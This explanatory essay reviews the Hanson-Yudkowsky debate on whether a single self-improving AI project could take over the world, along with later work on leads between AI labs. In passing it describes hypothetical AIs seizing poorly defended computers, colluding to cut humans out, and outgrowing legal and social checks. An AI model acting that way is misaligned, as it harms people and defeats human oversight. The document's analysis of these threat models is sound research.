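# Robin Hanson's case that a lead in artificial intelligence would not give one group decisive power

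## What did Hanson dispute in the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky?

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a theorist of artificial intelligence and a founder of the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2008 the two shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, where they debated in November and December whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it would take over the world. The institute later collected the posts and some of the comments in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In June 2011 they debated again at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, on the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs. Hanson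 reports in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) that the audience favored Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 afterwards.

The debate was about *foom*, a very fast rise in one AI system's abilities, driven by the system improving itself. Foom would be a *local takeoff*, a surge in capability confined to one project rather than shared across an industry or the world economy. If the surge went far enough, the project would have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson describes the scenario he takes Yudkowsky to believe in, in which a cheap AI in a basement, unnoticed and at first not very able, becomes powerful enough to take over the world in something like a weekend.

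On 18 November 2008 Hanson posted "Setting the Stage", a list of what he thought he and Yudkowsky already agreed on. Both thought that machine intelligence would bring almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working on how to make it "friendly". Both saw two feasible routes to it. Programmers might write it by hand, using a few big insights and many little ones, or engineers might build an *emulation* (*em*), a working software copy of a particular human brain. They agreed that mathematics and deep insight can beat trend-fitting and crude analogy, and that long-run trends are only weakly suggestive. They also agreed that many people say silly things about the subject, and that it is better to ignore these than to believe the opposite.

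Hanson and Yudkowsky differed modestly on which approach would produce machine intelligence first. Hanson guessed brain emulation, which he put two to six decades away, while Yudkowsky favoured hand-coding. They disagreed much more about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it at less than 1% and read Yudkowsky as putting it above 10%. In his printed comment on Hanson's post, Yudkowsky did not address the estimate Hanson attributed to him and objected only that the idea of an intelligence explosion belongs to I. J. Good.

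Hanson's 1% estimate covers a fairly narrow event. It excludes a project that gained the same power over several years in plain view, as well as a takeover by emulations.

### Fast growth, shared widely

Hanson doubts foom, but he also makes a growth forecast that he admits may seem preposterous. *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), his essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, sets out the forecast and treats human history as long stretches of steady exponential growth separated by abrupt changes of pace. Over roughly two million years of hunting and gathering, the population grew from some 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million people, doubling every quarter of a million years. Farming began about 10,000 years ago, and the farming population doubled every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. With industry, the doubling time of world output fell to about 15 years, a further 60-fold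 jump. Hanson also counts the arrival of humans, which brings the number of transitions to three. He ranks most inventions lower, including fire, writing and computers, because they appeared within an era without changing its basic growth rate.

Hanson argued that if another transition follows the pattern of the last two, the world economy will come to double every week to month. (Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives a range of about three weeks to three months, so the published figures are faster than his premises imply, but the difference matters little to the argument.) He argued that the change would also come quickly. Even if it were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth, and within two more years it might have grown a million-fold.

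Hanson argued that machine labour could do this. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a technology that replaces human time and attention affects nearly everything. Even radical nanotechnology, by comparison, would mainly cheapen the capital used in manufacturing, less than a tenth of the American economy. Emulations could replace human labour in this way. The first might cost many billions of dollars and the millionth a few thousand or less. They would not have to be cleverer than the people they copy, because cheap copies of ordinary skilled workers would be enough. In foom, by contrast, the growth comes from one system getting smarter.

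Hanson expected very fast change but denied that the gains would be concentrated in one place. In a June 2008 post, *Outside View of Singularity*, he argued that early adopters do profit from a new mode of growth, but that they had profited less at each successive transition. Britain started the Industrial Revolution and did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe, though Western Europe gained a good deal on everybody else. Hanson credited this levelling to better sharing of information, the growing dependence of groups on each other, and a shrinking number of generations per doubling. On the last point, if a pioneer's head start lasts a fixed fraction of a doubling time, it once lasted thousands of generations and now lasts less than one, which leaves little time for the pioneer's descendants to crowd out everyone else's. Hanson conceded that this reason is sensitive to changes in generation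 times, and it looks weak for software, which does not take twenty years to mature. He thought the other two reasons were robust, and they led him to expect only moderate inequality next time, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

### Whose concepts apply?

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky thought that history contained a close match for a self-improving AI, and much of their debate was about what to reason from instead.

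Hanson wanted to reason from the study of economic growth. Economists have spent decades modeling how large, broadly capable systems grow and testing those models on real cases, and in *Foom Debate, Again* he argues that we should learn from this work which features of a new case matter. He calls the three transitions a useful if weak prior. Dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but the overall rate jumped and stayed up only three times. An AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be one more factor. Hanson grants that it could make a difference, but he wants a reason, in terms that have already proved useful on other problems, to think it would cause another lasting jump when nearly all the other factors did not.

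Yudkowsky replied in "The Weak Inside View". An *outside view* forecasts from the record of similar past cases, and an *inside view* from the workings of the case at hand. When engineers know every piece precisely, as with the path of a moon rocket, the inside view gives exact results even for something nobody has done before. When a problem has causes similar to those of many others, and people tend to be too optimistic about it, the outside view does better. But when the underlying causes themselves change, Yudkowsky argued, past statistics stop being a guide, and the best anyone can do is trace the new causes and draw rough, qualitative conclusions. His example was Moore's law, the steady doubling of the computing power a given sum will buy. Human engineers produce that trend, and they have all thought at the same speed. If better-designed minds running a million times faster replaced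 them, progress ought to speed up, though he declined to say by how much.

Hanson did not strongly dispute that his series of exponentials might end. When asked how surprised he would be if it did, he put the probability between a quarter and a half.

The Moore's law example, though, is about speed. Faster minds in every laboratory would speed them all up, and Hanson already expected something similar from ems. He had complained in June 2008 that Yudkowsky's theory did not yet cover how unequal a transition would be. Three years later, in *Debating Yudkowsky*, he still insisted that the general advantages of silicon and self-modifiable code do not count towards foom, because every competing AI team has them.

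Yudkowsky's objection to Hanson's grouping was stronger. He wrote in "Whence Your Abstractions?" that using the one word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI very nearly finishes the thesis. His own account of history centers on *optimization*, the power to hit small targets in a large space of possible designs, and its major events are changes in whatever does the optimizing. Cats do not improve the natural selection that shapes them, and people improve their sciences with brains they have not yet begun to rewrite. An AI that could fully redesign itself could improve every part of what does its optimizing, a change Yudkowsky would compare only to the dawn of life. That comparison leads one to expect a single winner, because the first replicator had no trading partners and every living thing descends from it. Comparing AI to the steam engine instead leads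 one to expect many winners.

Hanson tried to test this history against the record. He reasoned that if changes in the optimizing process drive everything, the big accelerations among humans should coincide with writing and science, the inventions Yudkowsky had singled out. He thought they did not. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places before industry without being especially useful. Yudkowsky replied in "Observing Optimization" that he was trying to measure how fast new designs appear, which need not match changes in population or output. If wolves evolve to hunt better but eat more, for example, there may be fewer of them. The reply is fair as far as it goes, but a theory so loosely tied to growth data gives weak grounds for overruling a forecast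 built on them, even if the theory turns out to be true.

### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson had opened the November exchange with "Fund UberTool?", a story about an imaginary company. Toolmakers use tools, he wrote, so an improvement in one kind of tool can help people improve another, and sometimes the chain of help runs in a circle. When the circle is short and the help is strong, a whole set of tools may improve together very quickly, although such bursts of improvement usually die down. In the story, a firm called UberTool Corp believes it has found an exceptionally good set of tools and plans to spend millions on round after round of mutual improvement. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main advances to itself and use them to make its own tool developers more productive. It will wait until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries, and then do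 so, in effect taking over the world. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the firm had even a tiny chance.

The next day Hanson offered a real candidate, the American computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In a 1962 paper, Engelbart had proposed using computers to build just such a rapidly improving set of tools for human thought. He saw very early how much computer tools could help in making better computer tools, and he knew a lot about what they would look like. He then led a skilled team on that plan for years. In 1968 the team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, and also showed them hypertext, email and video conferencing. Although Engelbart never spoke of taking over the world, Hanson thought that if a head start on a powerful, self-improving technology could let a group do so, Engelbart's group was about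 as well placed as any could be.

Engelbart's team displaced almost nothing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made its members radically more productive, even at improving the tools. In "Friendly Teams" Hanson doubts that Engelbart lacked some key insight, and suspects that traveling forward in time to see modern software demonstrated would not have helped him much. Good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. Hanson then asks Yudkowsky why, if the UberTool plan is unreasonable, the same plan would be reasonable for a small team of AI minds.

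Yudkowsky found the comparison of a mouse with a self-improving AI flabbergasting, but he took the case seriously enough to write a long reply, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". He agreed that Engelbart would have failed as an UberTool. He argued that most of the work of having ideas happens in parts of the brain that people cannot observe in themselves, and that a word processor does not help with it. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing is fighting the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% shrinks to 2%, and little of even that goes into inventing better computers. Yudkowsky compared this to an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Run on its own code, it may speed itself up by half, but only once, because the faster version is no better at finding further improvements. He also borrowed *k* from nuclear physics, where it is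 the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off. A reaction grows if *k* is above one and dies away if it is below one, and Yudkowsky put Engelbart's *k* far below one.

Yudkowsky's second argument concerns size. A boost of 50% that leads to a further 10% and then a further 1% compounds to about 67%, which is too little to overcome an outside world with a thousand times as many brains. A group that creates only 1% of the progress it uses takes the other 99% from outside, like everyone else. Its private advantage applies only to the 1% it creates, so a 50% improvement there speeds up its progress by half a percent.

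This is very close to Hanson's own position. Yudkowsky differs by making an exception for a tool that is itself a mind, one that could automate more and more of the intellectual work now done by the outside world. Engelbart's failure is not evidence for or against that exception, since nothing he built could think. Hanson thought that even with such a tool, a single project would have to find on its own the thousands of small insights that had always come from a whole community.

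## Why did Hanson expect advantages to spread?

On 16 November 2008, the day after "Friendly Teams", Hanson generalized his question about Engelbart. If several firms are competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, how far ahead of the second best, or of the average, will the best one finish? "Friendliness Factors", which Hanson and Yudkowsky later reprinted with the rest of the debate, lists fifteen things that widen or narrow the gap.

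The gap between firms widens when design is lumpy, meaning that quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Cumulative advantage, where winning one round helps a firm win the next, also widens it. Interdependence narrows the gap, because a firm that needs inputs from others shares its gains with its suppliers. Information leaks let rivals copy the best design, and firms with shared standards can make more use of whatever leaks. Hanson also lists sharing deals, in which firms own big stakes in each other or form a cooperative. Such firms mind less if another firm wins, so they put up with larger gaps, but they also share more information.

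Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added several. The most important was *recursivity*, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He focused mostly on recursivity and cumulative advantage, which he thought explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson weighted the factors differently and did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

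### Leaks and the species barrier

Hanson drew his evidence for leaks from history. He had already argued that better sharing of information shrank the gains of early adopters, and he explained the rise of human brains in the same way. When protohumans evolved a better brain, chimpanzees could not copy it, because useful genes rarely cross from one species to another, so it could spread only as humans spread. Among humans, new ideas also travel by imitation and talk. In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans" Hanson expected the next jump in growth to be worldwide, unless the new barriers to sharing information resembled the one between humans and chimpanzees more than those of the farming and industrial eras.

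Yudkowsky thought one such barrier was obvious, since a person cannot install an improved cortical algorithm or faster neurons. Even if AIs traded every improvement among themselves, biological humans would be like a country that cannot adopt any of the new technology. He added that the AIs would then gain by agreeing to cut slow, defenceless humans out of the system. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace with each other, and that exterminating one group while preserving those institutions is far from easy. This dispute is serious, but it concerns AIs as a group, and a barrier between AIs and people gives no AI project a lead over the others.

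### Can AIs trade what they learn?

Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff required a barrier to sharing thoughts between AIs, and he argued for one in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality". Suppose two AIs each see an apple for the first time, form their own concept of it and build further thoughts on that concept. Their thoughts are then in effect written in different languages, even if both AIs run the same source code. If their designs also differ, sharing thoughts is much harder. Yudkowsky noted that AI programmers in 2008 could get databases of examples but could not buy ready-made learned content to plug into a new system. Relearning everything from the examples was easier, and cheaper computing would make it easier still.

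The same goes for improvements to an AI's own code. An AI can change its own program more easily than it can sell the change to an AI built differently. Yudkowsky conceded that major insights, such as a new general algorithm, might be worth selling. But AIs able to understand and adapt such an algorithm could already do AI theory, and he expected the explosion to begin at about that point, so trade would start too late to prevent it.

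In "Shared AI Wins", Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had mistaken the variety of a young field for a permanent condition. Almost every new technology first appears in many styles and later settles into one that everyone comes to see as obvious. Some cars once ran on steam, for example, and some mail travelled through pneumatic tubes. As people learn what works, the advantages of scale and of using what others use lock in the popular designs, and anyone who sticks with an unusual standard tends to end up on the margins. Commercial software firms also try much harder to make their systems compatible than academic visionaries, who have little reason to do so.

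Hanson seems to have the stronger argument about methods. Two AIs may be unable to read each other's concepts, but a programmer who learns how one works can try the same idea in the other, and so can an engineer who changes employers. The barrier Yudkowsky describes is stronger for what a system has learned, but it still depends on designs staying different. In 2008 he was extrapolating from the AI systems he knew, just as Hanson was extrapolating from cars.

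### Trade and self-sufficiency

Besides leaks and standards, which help the followers, Hanson pointed to interdependence, which limits what the leader can do alone. On 27 November he posted selections from his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky" (autarky means economic self-sufficiency), in which he complained that futurists keep imagining small units that make everything for themselves. For example, they picture space colonies that need almost nothing from Earth, although a self-sufficient colony under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier and hardly anyone wants one. He thought people picture the future this way because humans evolved in small tribes that were largely self-sufficient, and have not come to terms with how dependent they have since become.

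Hanson argued that a local takeoff needs an area of technology that is both autonomous and very powerful. Progress in that area must depend only on advances within it, which a small group can keep producing at will, and great progress there must alone let the group take over the world. Most technology meets neither condition. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but small groups that trade do too, and they remain far ahead of the isolated ones.

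Yudkowsky had already replied that day in "Total Nano Domination". He agreed that computing has not been autonomous, since Engelbart had to get his chips from a chipmaker and his electricity from a power company and could improve neither. But he argued that a factory able to build things atom by atom, including more factories and the solar cells to power them, would contain its own supply chain. If its owner also had emulated researchers, research and development would be internal too. At present, a laboratory that demonstrates a battery 50% better than its rivals' gets publicity but no immediate military advantage, because somebody still has to build the plant to make it. With such factories, a rival's weapons might incorporate the battery within minutes, making races less stable even between competitors who start out level.

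Hanson doubted that automation leads to local production. Different groups might each automate one part of the process and ship the results to each other, as firms do now. In "Whither Manufacturing?" he recalled that in the 1970s many people expected everyone to share a few huge computers. Personal computers proved them wrong, but by 2008 computing was becoming less local again. No general law determines whether technology makes production more local, so nothing guarantees that interdependence will last. Yudkowsky used his factory example to describe what would happen if it ended, but he conceded that such machines might well arrive gradually, in many countries at once, without giving anyone a sudden advantage.

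### Hoarding, and three kinds of landscape

As Yudkowsky pointed out, a project can take everything its rivals publish and keep its own advances secret. This possibility is harder to answer than complete self-sufficiency because the project still benefits from everyone else's work.

How much a group gains by hoarding its improvements depends on how much it can produce in private. Suppose it keeps up with all public progress and each year adds secret improvements worth 10%. It will need about seven years to become twice as good as its rivals. If the secret improvements also speed up its research, the gap will grow faster, and how much faster depends on how strong that feedback is.

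Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, thought the incentive to keep a technology private could be very strong in the case of brain emulations, or "ems". He argued that if only one firm knows how to make cost-effective ems, each dollar it spends on em researchers buys far more than a rival's dollar spent on people. The firm then has good reason to keep improving its ems in private, since selling the technology would probably mean losing control of it. Hanson replied that a firm using its own em gives up the rent somebody else would have paid for it. He argued that if supplying yourself at cost were such an advantage, firms would form large cooperatives to do it, whereas conglomerates usually do better when broken up. The economist James Miller added that a lagging firm with good long-term prospects could borrow what it needed to catch up.

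Shulman's answer to Miller also applies to Hanson's sharing deals. Loans work only while courts can enforce them. If a borrower used the money to bring about an intelligence explosion, its creditors could rely only on its honour. Hanson suggested in "Wrapping Up" that developers who feared being left behind could exchange shares with each other. In ordinary competition, that would make losing less painful. But if one firm became stronger than the legal system, its shareholders would receive only what it chose to pay them.

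Yudkowsky put the whole disagreement about sharing into a comment describing three possible landscapes of technology.

| Landscape | If projects do not share | If projects share |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody takes everything | Nobody takes everything |
| Somewhat steep | One project pulls ahead by compound growth and dominates | The leader makes only a small fraction of the progress and cannot dominate |
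| Upward cliffs, or progress that is hard to share | One project can take over | One project can still take over, by making the next discovery first or by leaving the pact and hoarding |

He placed nanotechnology in the somewhat steep landscape and AI among the cliffs. In his scheme, only the somewhat steep landscape lets people bring about a winner-take-all contest by expecting one, so Hanson's plea not to treat new technologies as wars would help only there. Hanson answered that anyone who calls AI far more winner-take-all than every earlier technology needs "a damn good additional argument", and that he had not yet seen one.

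The table also shows how much Hanson's conclusion depends on behaviour. Leaks, trade and standards would hardly matter on smooth ground, where nobody could dominate anyway. They matter where the ground is somewhat steep, because there the leader stays within reach only as long as most progress spreads between projects.

### Architecture, content and the theory of cities

Whether AI has cliffs depends on how lumpy its progress is, meaning how much of it comes from a few large advances. In "Wrapping Up", Hanson divides a system into its *architecture*, the most important and least modular features, and its *content*, the small modular ones. He argues that if AIs improve mostly by accumulating content, and most developers use common architectures, the AI industry might grow very quickly without any single project getting far ahead. A project could pull away only if architecture were powerful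 and the project found many architectural insights in quick succession.

Hanson illustrated the importance of content with a 2010 joke about cities, "Is the City-ularity Near?" By his figures, the land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, and with its buildings the area made up between a quarter and a third of the value of all real estate in the developed world. The value comes from how the city is organized, which nobody understands deeply. In the joke, some very clever people discover a mathematical theory of cities and use it to build a vastly better one. People pay trillions to live there, and the founders spend the money on a still better theory and finally on a war machine. Hanson thought nobody worries about this because nobody believes in such a theory. Cities work well because people have got many details right. He thought minds were the same, full of parts that depend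 on each other in ways no designer understands well enough to redesign all at once.

The analogy is weaker when it comes to experiments, because software is easier to experiment on than a city like New York. A programmer can copy a program, rearrange the copy overnight and discard it if it fails.

Yudkowsky answered the idea that minds are masses of detail by pointing to chimpanzees. They share about 95% of our DNA, and their brains are built on much the same plan at roughly a quarter of the size. Evolution searches blindly and had only a few million years to produce the difference, yet humans alone developed science. He concluded that a modest change in design can bring an enormous change in ability. He also held that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that it is the ability to learn many things rather than the knowledge of them. He therefore dismissed Cyc, the computer scientist Douglas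 Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson admired Cyc because Lenat had concluded from his earlier work that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little.

Hanson then supposed that a project finds twenty deep insights, each of which doubles its system's effectiveness and gives it just enough extra power to find the next. Twenty doublings multiply the system's effectiveness by about a million, which Hanson called "nowhere near enough". He explained in a comment under "What Core Argument?" that he was measuring total capacity to do things, something like economic output. The world contains roughly ten billion people, so by this measure anything able to take over the world must be about ten billion times as capable as one person, which takes some 33 doublings. A system that began at the human level would still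 be short by a factor of 10,000, or about thirteen doublings, after twenty insights. The AI in Yudkowsky's story begins far below the human level, so Hanson guessed that it would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or over sixty doublings, within about a week.

Yudkowsky did not recognize these numbers. He expected people to spend some years bringing an AI to a critical point, after which it would have to improve by two to six orders of magnitude to reach nanotechnology, with further gains to follow. That is about 7 to 20 doublings, and the top of the range is the millionfold gain that Hanson had called inadequate. They disagreed about whether a system that good would already be decisive. On Hanson's measure it would still produce far less than the rest of the world, while Yudkowsky thought it would soon have technology that the rest of the world could not match.

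Not every doubling needs an insight, either. Yudkowsky imagined an AI spreading onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, by renting computers or taking over badly defended ones. If output rose in proportion, that would amount to twelve doublings. He conceded that ten thousand times the computing power might make improvement only ten times faster. He also thought that correcting the obvious flaws in human thinking would speed up the mental part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

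### Hanson's argument after 2008

Hanson objected that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* assumed a local explosion without arguing for one. As Hanson read him, Bostrom thought probably only the first project would matter, because the delays between projects would be like the years and decades that separated countries in building nuclear weapons and rockets. Hanson asked how one small project could out-innovate everyone else combined. The rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can to write better software. If better software makes it easier to write more, that helps people outside the project nearly as much as those inside. Secrecy keeps others from building on the project's gains, but it also deprives the project of the sales that would pay for its growth.

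Hanson argued that a single project could not innovate enough to pull far ahead of everyone else, because "intelligence" just means being good at many mental tasks. A mind that is good at many tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, and one that innovates much better across the board needs better versions of them all. That would take far more innovation than a project the size of those that built bombs and rockets could produce. He compared Bostrom's scenario to someone in the year 1000 hearing that "industry" is coming and imagining it as a single object that a blacksmith could forge. Hanson thought that even being much better at learning would require being better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. Yudkowsky thought the ability to learn was much more unified. If he is right, a single improvement could raise performance on hundreds of tasks at once.

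Hanson made an exception for emulations. An emulation that almost works is of little use, so the last step could bring a sudden gain. In 2008 he conceded that if one group alone made the final breakthrough when computers were already cheap, it could gain enormous wealth. His argument against a monopoly is therefore weakest for emulations, the technology he thought most likely to come first.

In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson made the case against a local explosion in fifteen short claims, reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016). Several concern lumpiness. Hanson writes that in sixty years of research, high-level architecture has made only a modest difference to performance, new architectures have become rarer, and progress in algorithms seems to follow progress in hardware. He also answers the argument from chimpanzees: humans beat other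 primates mainly by sharing culture, which may have a threshold, so a small difference in brains could have had a very large effect. This explanation fits his general view well, because it attributes human success to being better at spreading innovations. But Hanson also concedes Yudkowsky's point that a small change in design can push a species past a threshold, with very large effects. The list is also more assertion than proof. When a reader complained that the works Hanson cites do not support him nearly as strongly as his wording suggests, Muehlhauser, a former director of Yudkowsky's institute, agreed.

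By 2017 Hanson had described a second way that foom might happen. A growing system might reach a natural threshold or a large economy of scale that raised its abilities out of proportion to its size, rather than finding one insight after another. He did not think this likely. Without foom, he argued, society could use law, competition, social norms and politics to control AI systems, much as it controls firms and governments, many of which are already more powerful than any individual. If one system outgrew the rest of the world combined, those checks might fail.

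At about the same time, Yudkowsky offered a real example of a lump. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, had learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games. Yudkowsky saw this line of work as strong evidence against the idea that an AI must slowly duplicate what human civilization has already worked out. Hanson answered that one very large earthquake should hardly change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, and that the same applies to one large gain in AI. He granted that two in a row would be stronger evidence. His reply holds for the size of the advance, but Yudkowsky was also arguing from the kind of advance it was, because a single method had replaced a large body of accumulated human content.

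*How lumpy AI services?* (Hanson 2019) begins with Marx and Engels, who predicted that a main monopolist would come to dominate each industry and that these monopolists would merge into a few firms running everything. Hanson likens this to the common expectation that wars naturally end with one empire ruling the world. The comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts of concentration that merely sound plausible, but it cannot settle how lumpy AI is, which depends on whether progress comes from a few big improvements or many small ones.

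Hanson also discussed lumpiness in an interview with the research group AI Impacts that September. Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, reports that Hanson thought human-level AI was a century away, perhaps several. This fits his view that minds have thousands of separate parts, which would take a long time to improve. AI has since advanced much faster than his estimate suggested, which counts somewhat against that view, but many firms can still share a fast advance.

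## Have leads in AI been as small and short as Hanson expected?

Hanson expected leads to be small and short, though he never denied that some project would be ahead at any given time. How much advantage a lead gives depends on how fast everyone is growing. If a follower is on the same growth path as the leader, and the *lag* is the time it needs to reach the leader's present level, then the leader's advantage is a factor of 2^(lag / doubling time).

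Output now doubles roughly every 15 years, so a six-month lead puts a group about 2% ahead. Hanson thinks output might double every month after the next transition. A six-month lead would then span six doublings and put the leader 64 times ahead. If a project would have 1% of the world's capacity without the lead, it would have 64 parts to everyone else's 99 with it, or about 39% of the total.

This illustration depends heavily on the assumption that the lag stays at six months while growth speeds up 180-fold. Faster copying could shorten the lag. With monthly doubling, a one-week lag gives an advantage of only about 17%. If lags shrink in proportion to doubling times, the advantage stays at 2% however fast the economy grows.

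### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a lead could matter even without foom. He assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with progress spread across many projects. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

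His evidence was mostly military. He argued that at several points in the industrial era, the strongest country could have beaten the entire world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If thirty years was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when everything moves 10 to 100 times faster. By the formula above, thirty years at today's growth rate gives only a fourfold advantage in output, so the argument depends more on better weapons than on greater production. His examples are also great powers, which start with much more than 1% of the world's capacity.

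Kokotajlo thought a project could build such a lead by hoarding its innovations, without out-innovating the rest of the world combined, and that investors could support it for years without sales. He also expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they would still depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but didn't build a bomb until four years after the United States did.

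Around January 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo explained that a key step in his argument was wrong because he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone starts innovating ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of months ahead. He compared the projects to two cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway. If each car relies on its own engine, the one that started three seconds earlier stays three seconds ahead, even as the distance between them grows. But if a wind blowing on both cars provides 90% of the acceleration, the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically.

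The wind stands for public progress. Secrets that give a six-month lead at today's pace would give a lead of about a day if general progress became 180 times faster. This correction brings Kokotajlo much closer to Hanson, and it makes the 39% example look unlikely for a project that gets most of its ideas from outside. The correction matters less if one company produces a large share of the progress itself. Kokotajlo guessed that producing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a decisive lead. He still thought that leaks would not speed up as much as technology, and that a decisive lead was probably more likely this time than in earlier accelerations.

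### Scoring the 2008 predictions

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective written when GPT-4 was new, reviews predictions from the debate that events had since tested. It concludes that Hanson did a little better overall.

Yudkowsky clearly won the argument about Cyc. Hanson had praised the "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" of its hand-built knowledge base, and expected serious AI projects to import its contents if knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat thought. Cyc's makers now say it has about 25 million axioms, but the leading AI systems need none of them. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc might contain too little knowledge or store it in the wrong format. Yudkowsky also deserves credit for expecting AI before brain emulations, though less, because both men had been very unsure about dates.

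Hanson was closer than Yudkowsky on the importance of computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps one from 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a human's with the right program. Hanson credited recent successes to hardware that had become cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. The breakthrough of 2012 was an image-recognition network called AlexNet, whose makers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. From then until 2020, the computing power used in training runs doubled about every six months. Algorithms matter too, and one commenter pointed to small models that matched much larger predecessors, but a project that needs vast numbers of chips could hardly grow unnoticed in a basement.

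Hanson was also largely right about sharing between AI projects. He predicted that AI designs would converge, and most developers now use one type of neural network, the transformer. An improvement to the transformer can help with speech, images and language, whereas Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay inside the project that made them.

The retrospective also agrees with Hanson about learned content, though this verdict is more doubtful. It does so partly because engineers can merge some image generators by averaging their internal numbers. Commenters objected that this method does not work for language models, and that companies mostly retrain their systems and discard the old ones. One commenter acknowledged that a language model can train on another's outputs, but did not think this amounted to exchanging thoughts. Training on outputs has still turned out to be a very useful way of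 copying learned content.

Later systems only partly support Hanson's side of the 2017 dispute over AlphaGo Zero. That program learned without human games, but DeepMind's later StarCraft II player needed them to get started, and GPT-4 learned from a large fraction of everything people have written. Hanson was right that accumulated human content would matter, but wrong about how a machine would acquire it. A general learning method absorbed it without anyone having to type it in as facts, which is nearer to what Yudkowsky expected.

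### How far behind are the followers?

All this concerns how AI spreads, which is separate from how large the leads are. Since 2024, there have been enough comparable tests to estimate the size of the leads.

The lead has changed hands among the top American laboratories. In late 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, traced each company's best models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests into one scale. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and it dominated for a time. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025, then caught up and took the lead. At their low points in 2024, OpenAI was 5.7 months behind the frontier trend and Google DeepMind was 7.2 months behind.

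To study wider gaps, researchers often compare closed models with *open-weight* ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, keeps a running series of these comparisons in *Open-weight models*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the UK government's testing institute of the gap in cyber abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which does similar work for the US government, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro against leading American models.

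| Date | Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Open and closed models, general ability | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months | CAISI |
| January to May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| August 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

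The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model for questions they have seen. In the same analysis, the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek's R1. CAISI's figure is also open to dispute. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, DeepSeek V4 did worse in the agency's private tests than the company's own report had suggested.

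The gap between Chinese and American models can also look small or large depending on the test. In October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference between the two countries' best models at around 3%, the lowest on record. Yet Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported British and American tests in which Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for top US models. Neither figure shows how far behind the Chinese models are in time, because a 3% difference on an easy test may take many months to close, while a 44-point difference on a test where models have only just begun to succeed may take very few.

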